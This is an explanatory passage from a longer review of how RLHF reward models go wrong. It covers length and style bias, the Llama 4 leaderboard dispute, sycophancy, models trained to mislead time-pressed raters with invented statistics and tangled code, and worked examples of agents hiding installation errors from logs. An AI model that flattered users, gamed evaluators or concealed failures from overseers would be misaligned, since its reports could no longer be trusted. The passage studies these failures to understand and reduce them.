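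To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because ln M explained 99.0%, the exact formula is less certain than the finding of sharply diminishing returns.

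A developer can use the formula to work out how much further to optimise after collecting more comparisons, but not how much to optimise initially, because p is unknown. Aouad and colleagues tested only Best-of-N and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, and left human preferences and actually training the language model to future work.

### Several reward models, or new comparisons

Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models that each score the same answer. The developer can use the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. If five reward models each independently overrate a strange answer 10% of the time, all five will do so only once in 100,000 times. But reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes. If raters favoured long answers, all five may overrate length, and taking the lowest score won't help much. Eisenstein and colleagues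 conclude in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Repeating the training cycle with new comparisons can also help, because the reward model then learns from kinds of answers that were unfamiliar to it in the previous round. When Stiennon and colleagues did this, the training data for their final reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by models trained against its predecessor.

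Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), and the total is:

gold score = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Using k rounds instead of one would add b·d·ln k to quality. With b = 0.3 and d = 3, four rounds would add about 1.25 standard deviations. The researchers didn't test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail after enough rounds, because otherwise quality would rise without limit. Fresh comparisons also don't reduce the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise, which affects a and not b.

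### Looking for disagreement

New comparisons are expensive, so it makes sense to collect them where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find answers whose reward conflicts with their probability under the original language model. The researchers sample several answers to a prompt and calculate how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the average for that prompt. They do the same for the logarithm of the answer's probability. The conflict score is the size of the difference between these two numbers. An answer whose reward is two standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is one standard deviation below average gets a conflict score of 3. People then review the answers with the highest conflict scores, up to a fixed budget, and the developer retrains the reward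 model on their judgements.

In one example, a user asked how to hide the dumping of toxic chemicals. Because the reward model had never learned about environmental harm, it gave a high score to a harmful answer that the language model was unlikely to give. In another, a user asked how to hide their violence from the police. The reward model correctly gave a high score to a response that urged them to stop, which the language model was also unlikely to give. The two models conflict in the same way in both cases, so a developer can use the conflict score to find answers to check, but not to determine which model is right.

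Liu and colleagues report that reviewing a small number of high-conflict answers improved results on two alignment tasks, even when they started with a biased reward model. But longer answers generally have lower probabilities, so some high conflict scores may reflect length more than real disagreement between the reward model and the language model. The method also assumes that an answer is fairly safe if both models score it highly. If both have learned from people who like confident answers, nobody will review a confident mistake, because it will produce no conflict.

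## Why do people sometimes prefer the less accurate answer?

A reward model can predict raters' choices well and still reward worse answers, if those are the answers the raters preferred. Sometimes raters can't tell which answer is better, even if they look closely. In other cases a closer look would be enough, but they pick the worse answer because it is longer, neater, more confident or more agreeable.

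### Longer answers

People's preference for long answers is fairly slight. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions and preferred the longer one 55.7% of the time. In a set of technical questions, where website users' upvotes decided the winner, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. It won 63.1% of the time in a set of conversations, but software chose those winners, so that figure doesn't directly measure human preference.

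The reward models trained on these comparisons favoured length much more strongly. On WebGPT, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length was 0.72. When the researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model against that reward model, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, the rewards barely differed, and 98% of the overall gain in reward came from the shift towards longer answers. Length accounted for about 73% of the gain on the conversations and 47% on the technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

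The reward model caused part of this increase. It could learn little from most of the comparisons, but length was easy to learn, and its most confident predictions followed length even when they were wrong. Optimisation then amplifies this effect, as in the example of the two metaphors for time. If length were all the reward model had learned, a 55.7% preference for longer answers would make the longer of two answers that were equally likely before optimisation about ten times as common as the shorter at β = 0.1.

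Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. AI models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% after ordinary preference training. On the conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer text but won only 48% and 52% of the time, so padding alone can't explain the result. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target by writing more descriptively. The AI raters may also have favoured length, so the experiment is better evidence of the reward models' weakness than of what people like.

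Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones gave mixed results. On the technical questions, the trained model's answers became shorter than the original model's, and the AI raters preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that the reward model trained on the unbalanced data had learned little except length. On the conversations, the correlation with length hardly changed.

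Length can also be a sign of quality. The careful answer to the tenant is longer than the blunt one because it mentions the lease, local law and the itemised list. A developer who penalised every extra word would discourage these details too.

### Style on a public leaderboard

LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It ranks models from the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model a single strength. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

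P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

The number γ measures how much voters respond to a style feature, and is estimated together with the strengths from the same votes. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a style difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have one of 0.33. The researchers treated headings, bold text and lists similarly and found that length mattered most.

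After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two smaller models that had placed surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, tying for first place on difficult prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may discount some real quality. If a model writes more because it explains its reasoning, and voters like the explanation, the formula may attribute their votes to length.

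Tone matters as well. In a later analysis by the site, now called Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. The analysis didn't hold accuracy constant, so the positive answers may also have been more accurate.

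A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 showed what a developer can gain from these tastes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, according to the text reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But users who tried the public version noticed that it lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

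LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement, also reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also changed its rules. Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions.

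Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the public version only 15th of 101 models at its release on an index of benchmark results. The gap between second and 15th doesn't cleanly measure the effect of style, because the two rankings covered different versions of the model and different competitors. Arena's analysis is better evidence, since the experimental version dropped in Arena's ranking once the formula accounted for formatting, emoji and tone.

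### Confident answers

A voter can see that an answer is long, but may not notice that its confident tone makes mistakes harder to spot. To test this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of paid raters mark specific errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while a separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5.

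Of the errors examined, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. A developer who trained on the overall scores would therefore teach the model that declining to answer is a worse fault than getting the facts wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The paid raters missed more factual errors in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions. The cautious answers in fact contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

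Asking raters to judge accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rater's general impression of an answer can influence the separate judgement. To check for this, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different request. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge whether it was true regardless of the request.

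Overall scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). It isn't clear which caused which, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar scores. The models differed in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

Hosking and colleagues let their raters use whatever criteria they thought important. A developer can instead instruct raters not to favour confident answers, but this may make the model hedge too much, as InstructGPT's behaviour suggests.

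### Answers that agree with the user

Suppose the tenant had added, "I think he's breaking the law." The blunt answer would then also appeal because it agrees with the tenant. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers measure it in at least five ways, but that the research doesn't test how people perceive the answers.

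In the best-known study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often repeated the error, although they could name the real poet when asked.

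All five had learned from human feedback, which made it a suspect but didn't prove it was the cause. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at the comparisons themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 judge which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, friendly, concise or in agreement with the user's views. They then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

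P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of weight × feature)

Each feature counts as +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap written as a weighted sum of named features, so the weights show which features raters were rewarding. The researchers started from the assumption that every weight was probably close to zero, which makes chance patterns less likely to produce large weights.

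The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, having more of any one feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was stronger.

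Raters rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement with the user, so a model trained on the data would not learn simply to agree. But the two features can conflict. If they had equal weights, a false answer that agreed with the user and a true one that didn't would each win half the time, and other features such as tone would decide between them. The weights depend on labels from GPT-4, which may have marked some persuasive falsehoods as true.

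### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

To test this conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. A user stated one of the misconceptions and asked for a comment. They prepared three kinds of reply: a bare correction ("I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph that agreed with the user. To produce the persuasive paragraph, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

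The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. This partly reflects a reasonable dislike of one-line answers that explain nothing. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

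The researchers also showed paid raters the falsehoods alongside corrections with explanations, and five people judged each pair. The raters tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, so they had no stated belief to defend. But they had been told not to look anything up, so some of their mistakes came from a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for agreement.

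The test was deliberately hard on the correct answers because each falsehood was the best of thousands of attempts, while the corrections weren't selected this way. The researchers say this may resemble a choice between the truth and the answer of a very capable sycophantic model. The test doesn't measure how often raters prefer falsehoods in ordinary data.

### Does training make models more sycophantic?

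Training had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. This made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model came to give more biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was already present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

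Even where choosing replies by reward reduced sycophancy, a better reward could have reduced it more. The researchers told a model to deceive, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the reply with the highest reward. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic. With an ideal scorer that always preferred a truthful reply if there was one, the figure was about 25%. Adding a request for honesty to the conversation before the reward model scored it also reduced sycophancy, though much less than the ideal scorer did.

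In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) later studied more stages of training, using 13 saved versions of models from five families. Pretrained models rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did so. When the objection named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes imitating example conversations as well as learning from preferences, so this finding doesn't show that raters were the cause. The researchers also identified a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, which may help explain why earlier studies had found sycophancy in pretrained models.

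### Which comparisons tilt the reward?

Shapira and colleagues worked out what kind of bias among raters leads a reward model to favour agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter, because a choice between two agreeing answers can't favour agreement over correction. For each such pair, let p be the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. The bias is then:

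B = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

The average covers all such pairs, weighted by how often the original model writes the answers in them. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and there is enough data, agreeing answers have a higher average reward exactly when B is positive.

B can be negative even when agreement wins a majority of votes. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each get 60% of the votes against any correction, and the tenth is so absurd that it gets 1%. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 for each ordinary answer and −4.60 for the absurd one, so B is about −0.09 and the average reward slightly favours correction.

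Like any comparison of average rewards, B predicts the direction of change only when training alters the model very slightly. At β = 1, the absurd answer has very little effect, and the rewards in this example would raise the odds of agreement by 35% even though B is negative.

If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, a small positive B doesn't guarantee that the reward favours agreement either. Shapira and colleagues prove that it still does if B is large enough compared with the formula's average error. If the true and predicted shares all lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, B must exceed 0.22 for the proof to apply. A B of 0.22 is equivalent to agreeing answers getting about 55.5% of the votes in every pair.

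This bias favours the user's side of a debate, whichever side that is. Raters could prefer answers that agree with the user whether the user supports or opposes rent control. A developer could therefore balance the opinions in the training prompts perfectly and still teach the model to agree with every user.

### How often does the reward favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt in real reward models. They used questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, choosing those where the user suggested an answer or challenged one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct them. They then scored all 128 with open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

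On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected them. The rate was slightly higher when users challenged an earlier answer than when they suggested an answer of their own, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest. On the rest of the prompts, the correcting answers had the higher average reward, so these reward models had not simply learned to reward agreement.

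The researchers didn't control for length or tone, so they can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of style. The instruction to agree may also have made the answers warmer or more confident. Not every prompt contained a real mistake. In one, the user asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue.

The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts into those where the reward favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction, and used Best-of-N with answers from a different language model. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with users more often in the first group and less often in the second. This confirms that selection follows the tilt even when the answers come from a new model. But the researchers used the same reward model to divide the prompts and to choose the answers, so the test can't show that biased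 raters caused the tilt.

The language model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO than before. This can happen even when most prompts favour correction, because the overall change also depends on how much agreement rises or falls on each prompt. For example, if agreement rose by 20 points on 35% of prompts and fell by 5 points on the other 65%, it would rise by almost 4 points overall.

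### Raters who judge answers to their own questions

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues reason that if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They conjecture that training on such judgements makes models more sycophantic than training on independent raters' judgements.

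Nobody has yet tested this conjecture, but it matters for chatbots that learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The tenant, unlike a paid rater, has a deposit at stake and has already taken a side. Independent raters would have no such stake, but they would still share common misconceptions and would know less about what the user needed.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction to the reward. Whenever the user's belief is false and the answer agrees with it, the developer subtracts a penalty. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is:

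penalty = β × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

An answer's weight is exp(reward/β), as in the covariance rule, and if the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the example with the absurd answer, the ratio at β = 1 is 1.35 and the penalty is 0.30. Subtracting it returns the odds of agreement to exactly what they were before training. Of all the models that don't increase agreement, the model trained with this penalty provably has the smallest KL divergence from the one that ordinary training would produce, so it keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the rest of the reward. But it also keeps any sycophancy the reference model already had.

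Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest using one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They didn't train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made Best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

Agreement is hard to detect reliably. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support that belief through what it mentions. A reply that only listed ways to recover a deposit would leave the tenant thinking that the landlord broke the law, without ever stating it. A language model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, much as it can learn to exploit a reward model.

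The developer also has to know which of a user's beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right, as the tenant may well be about the carpet.

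## What does training teach when raters cannot check the answer?

In an experiment OpenAI described in 2017, a robot was supposed to grasp an object while raters judged it on video. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to have a grip. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

The video didn't contain the information these raters needed to tell a real grasp from a convincing fake, so both earned the same reward. Raters of text can also lack the information they need. Someone comparing two answers to the tenant may not know the law where the tenant lives, and someone who sees only an AI agent's final report can't tell what it did along the way.

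### Judging against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

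The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. But a pilot study had shown that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule matched raters' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the raters matched each other (0.63).

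The raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
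|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of more answers after training, although the answers were barely more accurate, if at all. In the top row, raters were wrong more than half the time. They were still trying to check the answers. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

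Changes in the model's answers help explain the result. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which a rater cited as the reason for agreeing.

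The trained model's faulty programs had fewer obvious mistakes and a more tangled structure, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests. It was neatly organised, and raters could easily find the error.

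Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead raters.

### How far does the result reach?

The reading experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but do little to make the answers more accurate. When Chandna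 and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the language model and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the language model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the story.

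Wen's team replied that they withheld information deliberately, since people judging under time pressure can't read everything either. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model could read, because it stood in for a hurried rater, but a weaker reason to limit the language model, which a developer would normally let read the whole story. The reading results show what training can teach when neither the language model nor the reward model has access to the truth, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in practice.

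This criticism applies less to the programming result. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions were intact, and Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with people. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strong that effect is in ordinary training with paid raters. The original study also doesn't show whether experts, or the same raters given an hour, would have caught the errors.

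### Rewarding what the rater can see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see only part of what happened. Their rater reads a log of an AI agent's work, considers what might have produced it and averages the value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. The rater then chooses between logs based on this average, the apparent value, following the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary preference training learns the apparent value of the agent's work instead of its true value. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

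The rater overestimates some pieces of work and underestimates others. Averaged over everything the model does:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The model that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the model that is best. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the model that looks best, so raters must overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always produce the same log.

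One failure is deceptive inflation, in which a model raises its apparent value while making raters overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best model's. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The other is overjustification, in which a model makes raters underestimate its work less, but does worse work in the process. A doctoral student overjustifies by filling a one-hour meeting with every detail of last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

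Wen and colleagues' measurements fit this equation. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. When approval rises and accuracy doesn't, raters must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones.

### When hiding an error pays

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The agent can also add a command that keeps any error message out of the log. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, installing both is worth 11, installing only the driver is worth 1, and a failed CUDA installation lowers the total to −4, or −5 if the agent hides the failure.

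When the agent hides a failed CUDA installation, the log mentions only the driver, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure. The rater then values the log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, much better than the −4 for an error the rater can see.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
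| Tries CUDA and reports any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Preference training would teach the agent to hide errors. Hiding a failure earns a higher reward than reporting it whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra harm done by hiding the failure. Here r is 1, so reporting would earn a higher reward only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors meant the agent had hidden a failure.

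More suspicion doesn't always help. In another example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long record the rater would rather not read. Suppose NumPy installs successfully 80% of the time. Both packages together are worth 6, Python alone is worth 1, a failed NumPy installation brings the total to 0, and the long record subtracts 1.

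| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, suspicious rater | Apparent value, trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Installs NumPy with a long record | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Skips NumPy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The suspicious rater thinks a quiet log means a successful installation 10% of the time, and the trusting rater thinks 70%. Training on the suspicious rater's judgements teaches the agent to write long records, which is overjustification, while training on the trusting rater's judgements teaches it to skip the installation and still get credit for it. Installing NumPy quietly is never the most rewarding choice, however much the rater trusts a quiet log, because skipping the installation leaves the same log without the risk of a visible failure.

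### Can a developer correct for what raters don't see?

A developer who knew what the rater believed on seeing each log could sometimes work backwards to the true values. The trusting rater values a quiet log at 4.5, believing there is a 70% chance that the agent installed NumPy. Comparisons between less ambiguous logs show that Python alone is worth 1. If both packages together are worth x, then 0.7x + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, so x is 6, which is the true value.

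This fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 11, each case could be worth 11, or one could be worth 1,011 and the other −989, since both pairs average 11. Collecting more comparisons won't show which is right, because the rater would make the same choices either way. Even a developer who knew the rater's beliefs perfectly could end up with a reward that favours hiding errors.

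Lang and colleagues represent the rater's beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible course of events, and the true values as a vector G. The developer can learn only the product BG from the rater's choices, up to a constant. Their general condition is that the developer can recover G, again up to a constant, only if every change to the rewards for individual steps that alters G also alters BG.

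The researchers tried the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of these to luck. They also proved that when the condition holds, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. Finding out what the rater believes is the greater difficulty, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody reading a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to everything that might have happened.

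### Expert raters and AI critics

A developer can instead try to improve the judgements, but hiring skilled people and giving them more time helps less than one might hope. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed programs into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, yet they found far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

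CriticGPT also learned from human preferences, so its training could have had the same problem. Inserting bugs helped avoid this, because the contractors who rated the critiques had usually planted the bugs themselves and knew what a good critique should find. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

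The critics also report bugs that don't exist, and longer critiques catch more real bugs but contain more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer false ones. But a rater who can't check a program may also be unable to check a critique of it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and an AI fact-checker could judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the fact-checker, which could use a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Sending just those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

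On those difficult sentences, the fact-checker helped most when raters saw only its search results and quotations, which raised their individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right but worse than unaided raters if it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. With quotations and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

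As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose to 82.7%, and the quotations stopped helping. Seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences than they were without help.

### Setting two models against each other

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that a debater will expose errors that the judge would miss. In early tests, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing raters two opposing AI reports neither misled nor helped them.

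*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Initial accuracy was below 50% partly because about half of the participants already held a false belief about the wider topic.

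Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, sometimes the false one. This setup is closer to ordinary preference training, where a model argues for its own answer. The participants' accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still a noisy basis for a reward. Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight for confident voters, raised accuracy to 65.3%. People were right 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but only 27.6% of their judgements were that confident. Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight contests in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen model grew stronger.

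*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model. The same model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and, under different instructions, critiques arguing that the solutions were wrong. A weaker AI model, standing in for a rater who could not check the answers, gave the reward to whichever side convinced it. The researchers chose mathematics so that they could check the answers themselves, but they did not use those checks to set the reward.

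Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A model rewarded for correct final answers reached 77.3%. The critic's stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who can't check the answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote much longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques that exceeded a set limit of up to 150 words. But the limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake in enough detail for the judge to follow.

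## Does an answer that pleases the user also serve the user?

The tenant can rate an answer as soon as it appears, but may need months to find out whether it was good advice. The tenant may give the blunt answer a thumbs-up, send the landlord an angry demand, and regret the rating when the landlord replies with photographs of cigarette burns in the carpet. Checking the answer more carefully before rating it would only partly help, because the consequences haven't happened yet.

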